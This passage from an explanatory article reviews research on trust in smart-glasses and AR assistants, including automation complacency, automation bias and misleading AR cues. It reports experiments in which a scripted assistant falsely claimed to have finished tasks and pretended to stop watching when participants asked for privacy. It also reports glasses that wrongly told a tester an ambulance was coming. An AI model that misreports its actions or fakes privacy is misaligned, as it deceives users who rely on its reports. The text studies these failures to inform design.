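|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the assistant could see, hear and feel the lab | 4.27 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Confidence that it could carry out the requested tasks | 3.47 | 3.73 | 4.58 |
| Confidence that it had stopped watching and listening when asked for privacy | 2.67 | 3.27 | 5.07 |
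| Reliability | 3.87 | 4.23 | 5.18 |

The walking assistant scored significantly higher than both of the others on every row, but the standing body and the voice did not differ significantly. A human shape by itself therefore had little effect, and the higher scores came from movement that fitted the task, such as leaving through the door to speak to someone outside.

The privacy result is the clearest example of a false impression. When participants asked to be alone, the walking assistant left the room and the standing one closed her eyes and put on headphones. In both cases, the operator kept observing the participant. The assistant had told participants to shout her name when they needed her, which could only work if someone or something was still listening.

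*An Embodied AR Navigation Agent* (Yang, Hsiao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with a real AI model. Twenty people navigated a building using AR on a phone, sometimes with arrows alone and sometimes with the same arrows plus a virtual guide who talked, gestured and walked ahead. Both versions used GPT-4o to interpret requests and the same software to choose the destination. Participants still overwhelmingly judged the version with the guide more intelligent, with a median of 5 on a scale where 3 meant no difference. The effect on trust was smaller but still statistically significant.

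In two other studies, giving an assistant a visible body did not clearly increase trust. *Seeing is Believing*, a 2018 pilot by Haesler, Kim and colleagues, had 17 men use Amazon's Alexa as a voice and another 17 see it as a woman in an AR headset. Average trust that Alexa had done its tasks was 5.65 out of 7 for the voice and 5.99 for the woman, not a significant difference. Trust in the voice was already high, perhaps because the participants knew the product. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), a voice scored slightly higher for trust than a virtual human, with 7.5 against 7.05 out of 10.

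*Mitigating Over-Trust in Chat Companion Robot Interaction Using Augmented Reality* (2024) compared a virtual robot on a flat screen, a virtual robot in AR and a physical NAO, a small humanoid robot. The 30 participants met versions that performed well or badly and that used speech, gestures or both. AR was the most effective at raising trust and lowering distrust. Despite the paper's title, raising trust doesn't reduce over-trust, and would worsen it when the robot performs badly. The robot's performance also affected trust, so participants weren't judging by appearance alone.

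All of these results are ratings. The desert exercise also recorded behaviour, and people followed the suggestions at practically the same rate whether they saw the assistant or only heard it. Their final scores were also about equal with either assistant, and higher than without one. But the suggestions were designed to improve the score, so the experiment couldn't show whether a visible body makes people more likely to follow bad advice.

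Sound alone can suggest a body, which matters for glasses without a display. Cheng, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents*, had 24 people chat with a Gemini model through headphones for three minutes at a time. In some conversations the voice seemed to move around the room, and in some conversations participants heard footsteps, typing or pouring water. Both additions made them feel more strongly that the agent was in the room with them. Four people said the moving voice made them turn to look.

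However, the background sounds also made people like the agent less and feel that it was paying less attention to them and understanding them less well, perhaps because a companion who types while you talk seems distracted. The moving voice didn't have these drawbacks, but it didn't make the agent more likeable on a scale that included competence and trustworthiness. These results show that an assistant can seem more present without seeming to understand more. The conversations were casual and had no right answers, so we can't draw conclusions about advice from them.

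### Actions reported as done

When an assistant says "Done", the wearer reasonably infers that something in the world has changed. But the request may have failed, as the pharmacy reminder did, or the assistant may never have sent one. This happened with glasses on sale to the public, which told a Dutch tester that an ambulance was coming.

The 2018 lab-assistant experiment tested this inference directly. Participants first asked the assistant to switch on a lamp and saw it light up. They then asked it to close the lab's main door, pass on two messages and turn off the recording. It reported success each time but had done nothing. One of the messages was that the participant felt unwell, and the assistant replied, "I informed someone about the problem."

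When people only heard the assistant's voice, their confidence averaged 3.47, below the middle of the scale. It rose to 4.58 when the assistant walked off and came back before reporting. The walk gave no information about the door, but it looked as if the assistant was doing the part of the job that people couldn't see. Kim and colleagues expect the difference to disappear when users can see the result, as with the lamp. The false impression is therefore likely to matter most for actions in another room or on someone else's phone, which are also the ones people most want to delegate.

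### What designers gain from these patterns

These features don't show that designers intend to deceive. Meta presents Live AI as hands-free help with cooking and gardening, and makes the same case for sending messages without reaching for a phone. A person with dough on her fingers can't scroll through a recipe or crop a photo. If she had to name each object, confirm each picture and approve each step, the assistant might be less useful to her than a cookbook.

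In the desert exercise, giving the assistant a visible body seems to have offset much of the extra effort of listening to advice. On a workload scale from 0 to 100, participants averaged 29.4 with the voice assistant, 25.9 with the walking one and 23.7 when working alone. The walking assistant, a miniature woman, went to the item she was talking about, so participants could see which one she meant. One participant liked being able to keep working instead of "pausing just to listen".

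Walking helped there, but it created the false confidence in the lab-assistant experiment. Walking to the flashlight showed people which item the suggestion concerned, while walking out of the door falsely suggested that the assistant was about to speak to someone. A designer could keep the walk to an item and drop the walk out of the door, or let the assistant leave only when it has a real task to perform.

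The risks of other patterns are harder to separate from their benefits. With live video, the wearer doesn't have to decide when to take a photo, so she doesn't know which moments the assistant has seen. An unprompted warning is most valuable to someone who didn't know there was anything to ask about, who is also least able to tell when a warning is missing. Asking for confirmation would expose some mistakes, but *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* notes about Satori that frequent confirmation interrupts the task. A cook who has to answer "Have you added the garlic?" every two minutes will probably switch the assistant off or start saying yes without looking.

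## Why do people stop checking automation that usually works?

A wearer can catch many of an assistant's mistakes by checking for herself, but people tend to check less once a system has worked well for a while. Pilots and factory operators had this problem decades before smart glasses were sold. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. Engineers typically give the routine work to the machine and leave the operator responsible for anything abnormal. After hours with little to do, the operator must then notice a fault and correct it.

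Most experiments on this problem used desktop computers or flight simulators, and the researchers scripted the automation's mistakes in advance. The participants weren't talking to an AI assistant, so applying the results to smart glasses requires some inference.

### Missing an event and following a wrong alert

People show automation complacency when they monitor a system too little. Automation bias is relying on an automated cue to make a decision instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. The two overlap because someone who has stopped monitoring a system has little besides its cues to base a decision on.

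Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission and errors of commission. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. For example, a woman whose glasses usually warn her about bicycles might step off the kerb without looking because she heard no warning. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong alert or instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. If the glasses wrongly identify the next tram as hers, she might board it even though the number on the front is different. Errors of omission are mainly a risk with assistants that give warnings unprompted.

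### Steady automation and changing automation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. In two experiments, 40 people completed four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunctions the software missed. The share of malfunctions the software caught stayed constant for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

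When people had other tasks to do, those using software with constant reliability were detecting far fewer of its failures after about 20 minutes than those using software whose reliability changed. When watching for failures was their only task, people detected them very efficiently with both kinds of software.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail what appears to be the first of these experiments, which had 24 participants. The screen showed four gauges with moving pointers. When a pointer drifted from the centre, the software normally turned on a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the software missed the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, of which the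 software caught 14 (87.5%) at high reliability and nine (about 56%) at low reliability. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the manual tasks, but warned them that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch what it missed.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten-minute block. In each of the other 11 blocks, people with changing software did better. After the fourth block they caught more than 80% of the failures, while people with steady software continued to catch few. For the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the software off. The steady group then improved but never caught up.

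When the software's reliability stayed constant, its level made no significant difference to how well people monitored it. Those whose software missed seven of every 16 malfunctions monitored it about as badly as those whose software missed two. This doesn't fit the idea that people relax because automation is good. The researchers explained it with the psychologist Ellen Langer's concept of "premature cognitive commitment", in which a person forms a view of a device at the first encounter, and the view hardens if each later encounter is the same. By this explanation, changing reliability would keep the view from hardening. But 24 people split between four versions of the experiment are too few to rule out a modest effect of the level of reliability.

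*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) offers an explanation of complacency that doesn't require operators to be lazy or smug. Its simulated network, a simple learning system, reproduced both the basic complacency effect and the effect of changing reliability. This match doesn't prove that people learn the way the network does.

Someone who consults her smart glasses while cooking or cycling is in a similar position to the participants who had several tasks at once. Her assistant's reliability also changes with the light and the kind of question, but she may not become more alert, because she often gets no sign that an answer was wrong and the assistant may seem steady to her. The participants, by contrast, could see a drifting pointer whenever they looked at the gauges.

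### What happens when the prompt is missing or wrong

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's 1999 experiment compared how people with and without an automated aid handled the same events. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the method. Eighty students completed eight trials of just over eight minutes on a PC. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half also had a simulated aid, a panel that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

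The session contained 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six. The table shows the average for each group.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the six the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | no instructions given |
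| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same results as percentages. People with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while people without it missed 3%. Those with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Only one person resisted all six, and 23% followed every one.

The aid still improved the students' overall score. With it, they gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled well and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. But if a mistake on one of those 12 did nearly twice as much harm as a mistake on the other events, the aid would have no net benefit.

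The students followed wrong instructions even though, on average, they underestimated the aid's reliability. They thought that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were right, but the true figure for both was 94%. Like the driver who parked despite distrusting her glasses, they relied on advice that they rated poorly.

Students may have followed wrong instructions because they felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map. Those who reported this feeling followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Those who thought that more of the aid's instructions were wrong followed fewer of them (−0.44). But the students answered these questions after the session, and some may have been explaining their own mistakes to themselves.

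The aid didn't free up their attention either. They found the session as difficult as the other students did, reported as much effort, and followed the moving target no better.

Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take shortcuts. She and her colleagues also suggested that people make less effort when they share a task, even if the partner is a computer, and that they treat the computer as an authority. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. In a second study, she gave some students a human partner who was also responsible for monitoring, and the 48 pairs made no fewer errors than 48 students working alone. Displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction didn't reduce errors either.

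Professional pilots made similar errors in a simulator when the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

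### Where attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explains both complacency and automation bias largely through attention. A person with several things to do tends to take attention away from the automated task, because it usually goes well without her. When she looks away and nothing goes wrong, looking away seems safe, so she does it more often. When the automation does fail, she is likely to be looking at something else. She may start paying attention to it again, but only if she notices the failure.

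Attention also helps explain why people follow wrong prompts. They may never look at the gauge, or they may look without taking in what it shows, because the prompt has already led them to expect a certain reading. A driver who has just heard "Yes, you can park here until noon" might glance at a sign with three panels and notice only the one that matches.

According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency affects both experts and novices, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. They say automation bias also affects teams, and that training and instructions may reduce it but can't prevent it.

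More recent studies of medical AI show that the problem is not limited to students or to the automation of the 1990s. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong recommendations from a decision-support system made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience.

Research on driving is less consistent. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that studies disagree about how partial automation affects mental workload and how often drivers look away from the road. Some studies found that drivers looked away much more with the automation on. A person supervising a car may still feel that she is driving, whereas someone who has asked her glasses a question may consider it answered once she hears the reply.

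Even a conscientious person can't watch all the time. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a commentary drawing on psychology and neuroscience, argues that perfect vigilance is fundamentally impossible. An assistant is therefore unsafe for everyone if it relies on the wearer to check every answer during a two-hour session.

### When the system also chooses the action

The harm from not checking also depends on how much of the job the system does. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They distinguished four stages of work. In their health care example, a system can draw attention to an abnormal symptom, combine the symptoms into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or carry out the treatment. A system counts as more automated if it covers later stages or does more of the work within a stage.

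For each experiment, the researchers ranked the systems by degree of automation and compared that order with the order of the results. They used a rank correlation called Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). The table gives the averages.

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
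| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| The person's awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| How much work the person felt she was doing | 12 | −0.24 |

So more automation tended to help people while it worked and leave them worse off when it failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. The result for workload was weak, and in two of the 12 experiments more automation made people feel busier.

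The pattern was strongest in six experiments that compared systems for interpreting information with systems that also selected an action. In these experiments, the correlation rose to 0.68 for normal performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The suggested reason is that people stay aware of what is going on when they choose the action themselves. The −0.90 is uncertain, however, because the individual results indicate that only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown.

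For a headset assistant, this is roughly the difference between "The leaflet says one tablet every eight hours" and "Take one now". After hearing the first, the wearer still has to remember when she took the last tablet. The second removes that step, and with it a chance to notice a mistake. But the automation in the meta-analysis broke down completely, so people had to take over the task. When an assistant gives one wrong answer in its usual voice, the wearer doesn't know she needs to take over.

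Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. They argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, not just in degree, and that complex ones behave in essentially unpredictable ways. Their objection also applies to a wearer on a busy street, who has far more to deal with than four gauges and a joystick.

### Can it be sensible not to check?

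Moray and Inagaki (2000), quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, objected that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals. It may be right to check a system only occasionally if it seldom fails. Even an operator who divides her attention as well as possible will be looking elsewhere when some failures occur, so a missed failure doesn't prove that she was careless.

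The usual reply is to keep the concept of complacency but test for it more strictly. Researchers have to work out how often an ideal operator would have checked, then show that the real one checked less. The 1993 experiment showed only that one group detected fewer failures than another, not that either group checked too rarely.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts such a comparison. The model calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and measures how much worse other ways are. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently, which is consistent with complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over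 time. If growing complacency had caused their poor performance, their monitoring should have become less efficient.

The term "over-reliance" can be similarly misleading. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that it misrepresents why people miss things when an alerting system gives no alert, and that it leads organisations to favour training or new procedures that don't address every cause. For example, a wearer might miss a bicycle because her glasses had just drawn her attention to a bus, not because she took the lack of a bicycle alert to mean the road was clear. Telling her to trust the glasses less would then do little to help.

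A simple rule shows what "checking enough" could mean for a single answer. Check when

(1 − r) × d × L > c

Here r is the assistant's reliability, so 1 − r is the chance that the answer is wrong. The chance that checking would reveal an error is d, the loss from an undetected error is L, and the cost of checking is c. The left side is the average loss that a check prevents. L and c must be in the same unit, such as euros.

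Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver asks her glasses whether she may park, and the assistant is right about 95% of parking signs. The signs are confusing, so reading one herself would reveal only 80% of the assistant's errors. If a fine is €100, a check prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.8 × €100, or €4. She should therefore check if the sign is beside the car and reading it takes €2 worth of her time, but not if she has to walk to the end of the street and that takes €5 worth.

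Over 100 such days, a driver who never checks pays five €100 fines, or €500. A driver who always checks pays one fine plus the cost of 100 checks, which comes to €300 if each check costs €2 and €600 if each costs €5. At €5 a check, never checking is cheaper, even though the driver accepts five wrong answers and each counts as over-reliance. She would be complacent only if she also skipped checks when they cost €2.

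How much checking is worthwhile depends as much on what a mistake could cost in money or harm as on how reliable the assistant is. If the assistant is equally reliable on two questions and a check is equally likely to find an error, checking a restaurant tip that could waste €5 might be worth 20 cents, while checking a medicine dose where a mistake could do €10,000 worth of harm would be worth €400. A wearer who checks every answer equally often will therefore check some too often or others too seldom.

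The rule is hard to apply because the wearer seldom knows r for the kind of question she is asking. She can learn it only by checking answers or by suffering the consequences of a mistake, and many mistakes have no consequences that she can trace to the assistant. An occasional check is therefore worth more than the rule implies, because it also helps her judge how much to trust the next answer. The rule also does not account for the possibility that she will misread the sign and reject a correct answer.

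Under this rule, the students in the 1999 experiment may have been justified in not checking the gauges. Checking took little effort and would have revealed nearly every error, since the gauges were on the same screen and always right, and the students themselves estimated that almost one instruction in five was wrong. But they were taking part for course credit, so an error may have had almost no consequences for them. With L close to zero, even a glance may not have been worthwhile. The pilots are a better test of whether people check less than they should, since they said in the questionnaire that they should have looked for other signs of fire.

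### Why a better assistant may bring a smaller gain in safety

If people check less as an assistant improves, they lose part of the benefit. In an invented example, an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. Its users check often and catch 80% of the errors, so 20 get through. A new version makes only 20 errors, but its users have relaxed and catch 30% of them, so 14 get through. The assistant makes 80% fewer errors, but the number that get through falls by only 30%. If users had still caught 80%, only 4 would have got through.

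A smaller improvement could even increase the number of errors people miss. If the new version made 30 errors and people caught 30% of them, they would miss 21, one more than before.

This can happen even when everyone follows the checking rule. Suppose again that an undetected error costs €100, a check costs €2, and a check reveals 80% of errors. With the old assistant, which is right 90% of the time, a check prevents an average loss of €8, so users should check every answer. In 1,000 answers, 20 errors get through. With the new assistant, which is right 98% of the time, a check prevents an average loss of only €1.60, less than it costs, so users should stop checking. All 20 of its errors in 1,000 answers then get through.

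The number of undetected errors hasn't changed, so the users are no safer, but they have saved 1,000 checks, worth €2,000. A company that expected 80% fewer accidents because its assistant made 80% fewer errors would be wrong, even if its customers had behaved sensibly. The €100 is only what an error costs the wearer. If errors also harm other people, such as a cyclist who has to swerve when a wearer steps into the road, the wearer may stop checking too soon.

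## Do people miss more errors when a cue is fixed to the object itself?

A world-anchored cue spares the wearer from searching for the object the assistant means, but it can also lead to mistakes. If the cue marks the wrong object, the wearer may accept that object without looking at it closely. Even when the cue marks the right object, she may concentrate on it for so long that she misses something more important nearby, which researchers call attentional tunnelling.

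People often follow a wrong arrow in a headset. But in two headset experiments, they followed a wrong mark on a small map about as often, so fixing the cue to the object may not be what causes the errors. The evidence on attentional tunnelling is mixed. These headset experiments used scripted cues to simulate the AI, and most participants were students or soldiers.

### Why an anchored cue is faster

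Someone looking for one object among many usually checks one candidate after another until she finds it. On average, she will have checked half of them by then. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, write this as

search time = a + nT/2

Here n is the number of other objects, T is the time to look at one and reject it, and a is the time to confirm the target and respond. An arrow that points at the target shortens the search to a + T, because the person has only one object to look at. A map of the room adds the time needed to work out which real object matches the mark on the map. A picture of the target doesn't show its location, so the person still has to search, but can skip objects of the wrong colour or shape.

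In *Visual Search in Augmented Reality* (2022), Warden, Wickens and colleagues measured these differences with cues that were always right. Twenty-four people wearing a HoloLens 2 searched a room containing 32 objects built from toy bricks. They took 10.2 seconds on average without a cue, 9.2 with a picture, 6.7 with a map and 4.9 with an arrow. They chose the wrong object in 18.8% of searches without a cue and 7.3% with the arrow.

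These times fit the formula if T is about a third of a second and a is about 4.5 seconds. With 100 objects instead of 32, an unaided search would then take about 21 seconds, while a search with the arrow would still take less than five. Almost all of the time with the arrow is a, which includes checking that the marked object is the right one. A person in a hurry who has an arrow can therefore save little time except by checking less.

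### Following a cue to the wrong object

In their 2023 experiment, Warden and colleagues introduced wrong cues. Fifty-six psychology students sat in a room with 48 brick objects spread in a half-circle around them, on a shelf, a table and the floor. Before each search they studied a picture of the target for five seconds. They then looked for it either without help or with one of three cues in a HoloLens 2:

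- a green arrow that kept pointing towards the object as they turned their heads, and became a circle when they looked at it;
- a map at a fixed place on the display, showing the room from above with a box around the target;
- a picture of the target, also at a fixed place on the display.

Half of the students got only correct cues. The other 28 got a faulty cue in two of the 12 searches with each type of cue (17%). In those searches, the target was missing from the room and the arrow or map marked a similar object. The correct response was to select a plain blue object that stood for "not present". The researchers had warned these students that they might not be able to rely fully on the cues, but gave them no feedback during the test.

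The arrow was the fastest cue and saved about ten seconds compared with searching unaided. The map took two or three seconds longer than the arrow, and the picture took about 15 seconds longer, which made it slower than no cue. Students who knew the cues could be wrong searched as quickly as those who knew the cues were always right.

When the cue was right, the students with imperfect cues made errors in 11% of searches with the arrow and 20% with the picture. The error rate without a cue was 35%. When the cue was faulty, errors rose to 87% with the arrow and 57% with the picture, and the results for the map were nearly identical to those for the arrow. (One passage gives 57% as the share of correct answers with the picture, which contradicts the article's other figures.)

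Students also took much longer to reject a wrong arrow than to accept it, with correct responses taking 41 seconds on average and errors 11 seconds. A student who doubted the arrow might have to search the whole room before deciding that the target wasn't there.

Warden and colleagues conclude that the most effective cue was also the one that people followed most blindly. But comparing the arrow with the picture isn't quite fair, because on the faulty searches the picture still showed the true target, so students could compare it with the lookalike. With the arrow or the map, they had only their memory of a picture they had seen for five seconds. Some students who selected the marked object may have checked it carefully but misremembered the target.

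Comparing the arrow with the map is a better test of anchoring, because both showed the same wrong location. Students followed the arrow and the map about equally often, although only the arrow was fixed to the object. This suggests that people stop searching once a cue singles out one location, wherever the cue appears. However, with only 56 faulty searches for each cue, the experiment could have missed a modest difference between the two.

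Some students also rejected correct cues. Students who knew their cues were always right still made errors in 8% of searches with the best cue, even though they could have avoided every error by following it.

Warden (2024) continued this work in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* with three more groups of students and more natural scenes. The final analyses included 47 students who used a wide desktop screen, 33 who used a HoloLens 2, and 40 who used a VR headset in which they moved along a path at walking speed. They searched open country for objects such as rocks and logs. The cues included arrows, maps and a line that ran from the middle of the display to the object. In one half of the session, the cues were again wrong on 17% of trials, but this time the real target was always somewhere else in the scene. The table shows how often the students made errors in that half, averaged over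 the cues that gave a location.

| | No cue | Cue right | Cue wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop screen | 13% | 3% | 25% |
| HoloLens 2 | 25% | 3% | 51% |
| VR headset | 48% | 13% | 58% |

On all three devices, students failed more often with a wrong cue than with no cue. The difference was 26 percentage points with the HoloLens but only about ten in VR, where students failed almost half the time even without a cue. Warden suggests that the HoloLens's narrow field of view may have made students depend more on the cue. They had to turn their heads to see most of the scene, so checking took more effort.

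These experiments offer little evidence that people follow the best cue most blindly. With the HoloLens, students were fastest with the line to the object of all the single cues, but when it was wrong, they made about as many errors with it as with the map or with an arrow that showed only the general direction. Pairs of cues helped more than single cues when they were right and led to more errors when they were wrong, though the increase in errors across the three experiments was small. Each student saw only one wrong example of each cue or pair, so these comparisons are rough.

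There is less evidence about labels, which smart glasses are also likely to show. Anspach (2025), in *The Impact of Manipulative Content on Human Performance in Augmented Reality*, had 19 people play a card-matching memory game while a HoloLens 2 displayed information beside the cards. They made fewer errors when the information was helpful than when it was misleading. The helpful labels may have improved their play, so the difference doesn't show how much harm the misleading ones did.

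### Missing what the cue does not mark

A correct cue can still contribute to an accident. Suppose a wearer follows an arrow to the right platform at a station and walks into a luggage trolley on the way. The arrow may have kept her from looking at anything else.

Yeh and Wickens (2000), in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, tested this with 16 military personnel, who searched simulated terrain for camouflaged targets. Half steered through the terrain, and the others watched the route someone else had steered. The display marked some of the targets, and the marks were correct either 100% or 75% of the time. The researchers also varied how detailed the terrain looked.

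The cues helped people find the targets they expected, but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. According to Warden, the unexpected targets were also more important, and the participants knew this. A related earlier experiment used a nuclear weapon as the unmarked object.

People noticed more of the unexpected targets when the cues were sometimes wrong. Warden suggests that they trusted an unreliable cue less and so looked around more. That would fit the older finding that people monitor automation better when its reliability changes. But designers can't solve the problem by adding errors, because wrong cues made people worse at finding the marked targets. According to Warden, participants accepted a wrongly marked object as the target 40% of the time.

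Neither more realistic terrain nor steering through it directly increased trust in the display. This offers some reassurance to designers who worry that a realistic picture will make people trust its labels more, but with only 16 people, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Yeh and Wickens's later article, *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), also describes 16 military personnel and cues that were right 100% or 75% of the time. Yeh's dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), reports the same findings. The three publications probably draw on the same data, so they shouldn't count as three separate confirmations.

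Tunnelling may also depend on whether cues appear in a headset or on another display. Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003), in *Head Up versus Head Down*, compared cues on a helmet-mounted display with cues on a handheld one. A handheld display forces people to look back and forth, while a helmet display adds clutter over the scene. Warden and colleagues report that this line of research found a benefit from helmet cues but also a smaller drawback, because people missed more small, unmarked targets. Some of those misses may have happened because marks drawn over the scene covered part of it or made it harder to see, and not because of where people directed their attention.

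The most striking figures come from surgery, although the participants looked at a video instead of wearing headsets. In *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation*, Dixon and colleagues (2013) asked 32 surgeons and trainees to guide an endoscope, a thin camera, to a target point in a cadaver. They randomly assigned 17 to the ordinary video and 15 to the same video with outlines of the anatomy drawn over it. The researchers had placed signs of a critical complication and a metal screw near the target, and the participants weren't expecting either.

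| | Ordinary video | Video with AR outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the complication | 7 of 17 | 0 of 15 |
| Noticed the screw | 7 of 17 | 1 of 15 |
| Noticed at least one of them | 12 of 17 | 1 of 15 |
| Median distance from the target point | 4.1 mm | 2.1 mm |

The outlines roughly halved the surgeons' typical distance from the target point, but nearly everyone who used them missed both findings. More accurate outlines would not have solved this, because the surgeons missed things the outlines were never meant to show. The group was small, but a difference of 12 out of 17 against one out of 15 is very unlikely to be chance. Because the outlines took up part of the picture, we can't tell from the experiment whether tunnelling or clutter caused the misses. The experiment also doesn't show how often surgeons would miss a complication during a real operation, when colleagues are also watching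 and a patient's life may depend on it.

Warden tested for the same problem in three later experiments and found no clear effect. In one search out of six, the scene also contained an explosive device, such as a landmine, which the cues never marked. On the desktop screen, students missed it 48% of the time when a cue marked the ordinary target and 43% of the time when there was no cue. With all three experiments combined, the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from one percentage point fewer misses with a cue to ten points more.

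The instructions may explain why the surgeons did so much worse with AR while the students did not. Warden's students had studied pictures of the explosives and knew that finding one took priority over the ordinary target, so they had a reason to keep looking around. The surgeons had no warning that there was anything else to find. Someone wearing smart glasses on a street is somewhere in between, because she knows there are cars and bicycles around but not that one is about to turn the corner.

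Even with a warning, the students using the HoloLens missed about 65% of the explosives, and the rate was similar with and without a cue.

Anchoring might reduce tunnelling in some cases. Warden cites other studies in which people tunnelled less with cues tied to the scene than with cues fixed to the display. A possible reason is that people have to look away from the road to read a map in the corner of the lens, but not to follow an arrow on the pavement.

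### When the cue lands beside the object

An assistant can identify the right object and still put the cue in the wrong place. To place it correctly, the headset has to measure which way the wearer's head is pointing. An error of one degree in that angle moves the cue by less than a centimetre on an object half a metre away, but by about 17 centimetres at ten metres, which is enough to put a name above the wrong person in a crowd.

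In *Investigating the relationships between user behaviors and tracking factors on task performance*, Gottsacker, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) tested two such errors at the University of Central Florida. In one experiment, every label sat a fixed distance to the side of its object, which researchers call a loss of accuracy. In the other, the labels jittered from side to side around the right place, which they call a loss of precision.

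Eighteen people stood in a room whose walls showed a desert with ten groups of three simulated people, ten metres away. In each group, one person wore a red armband and two wore blue ones. An AR headset placed a red diamond above each person with a red armband. The participants had to turn in a full circle and select everyone wearing red. The researchers left the diamonds in place, shifted them by one or two degrees, or made them jitter by up to one or two degrees.

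The participants also received instructions on how far to rely on the diamonds. In different trials they used only the diamonds, checked the diamond and then the armband, checked the armband and then the diamond, or used only the armbands. The table shows the effects of the two kinds of error.

| | Fixed shift | Jitter |
|---|---|---|
| Errors when people used only the diamonds | Rose clearly at two degrees | More wrong selections at one degree than at none; weaker effect overall |
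| Trust ratings | Fell with each added degree | Fell with each added degree |
| Reliance ratings | Fell with each added degree | Fell with each added degree |
| Rated difficulty | Higher at two degrees | No significant change |

So the jitter damaged people's opinion of the system more than their results. Gottsacker and colleagues mention a similar mismatch in an earlier study, where participants thought jitter harmed their performance most but the measurements did not support this. A jittering label is visibly faulty, but a person can often judge where its middle is. A label with a fixed shift looks steady and may line up perfectly with the wrong object. The fixed shift is therefore probably more dangerous outside a laboratory, although this experiment didn't test whether people notice it less.

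Checking the armband prevented most of the extra errors. With only the diamonds, people made about one error of each kind (selecting a blue person or missing a red one) per ten targets, even when the researchers added no shift. They made significantly fewer errors with any of the other three methods in the trials with a shift or jitter. Looking at the diamond first and then the armband was not significantly slower than using the armbands alone. A brief look at the real object can therefore catch a misplaced label in little extra time, but only if the object has a visible feature to check, such as an armband, which two identical valves on a boiler may lack.

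The reliance scores in this study come from a questionnaire. Because the researchers told participants how to use the diamonds, the experiment can't show whether lower trust would have made them check more often on their own. The participants also knew that each diamond belonged to the right person and that only its position could be off. With a real assistant, a wearer who sees a label between two people has to consider that either the label or its position could be wrong.

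The acceptable amount of misplacement depends on the task. Gottsacker and colleagues cite work on surgical displays in which average errors below five millimetres are acceptable for small objects within reach. At half a metre, five millimetres is an angle of about 0.6 degrees. The same angle would shift a label by ten centimetres at ten metres, which would hardly matter for a shop sign but could matter for a name tag. Gottsacker and colleagues recommend that AR systems monitor their own tracking quality and possibly hide the labels when tracking becomes too poor to be useful.

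### Is the faster cue worth its failures?

The results of the 2023 experiment with the brick objects give a rough answer. The table applies the experiment's accuracy figures to 100 searches, 17 of them faulty, on the assumption that people without a cue do equally well on both kinds of search.

| Correct responses | No cue | Picture | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 83 searches with a good cue | 54 | 66 | 74 |
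| In 17 searches with a faulty cue | 11 | 7 | 2 |
| *In all 100 searches* | 65 | 74 | 76 |

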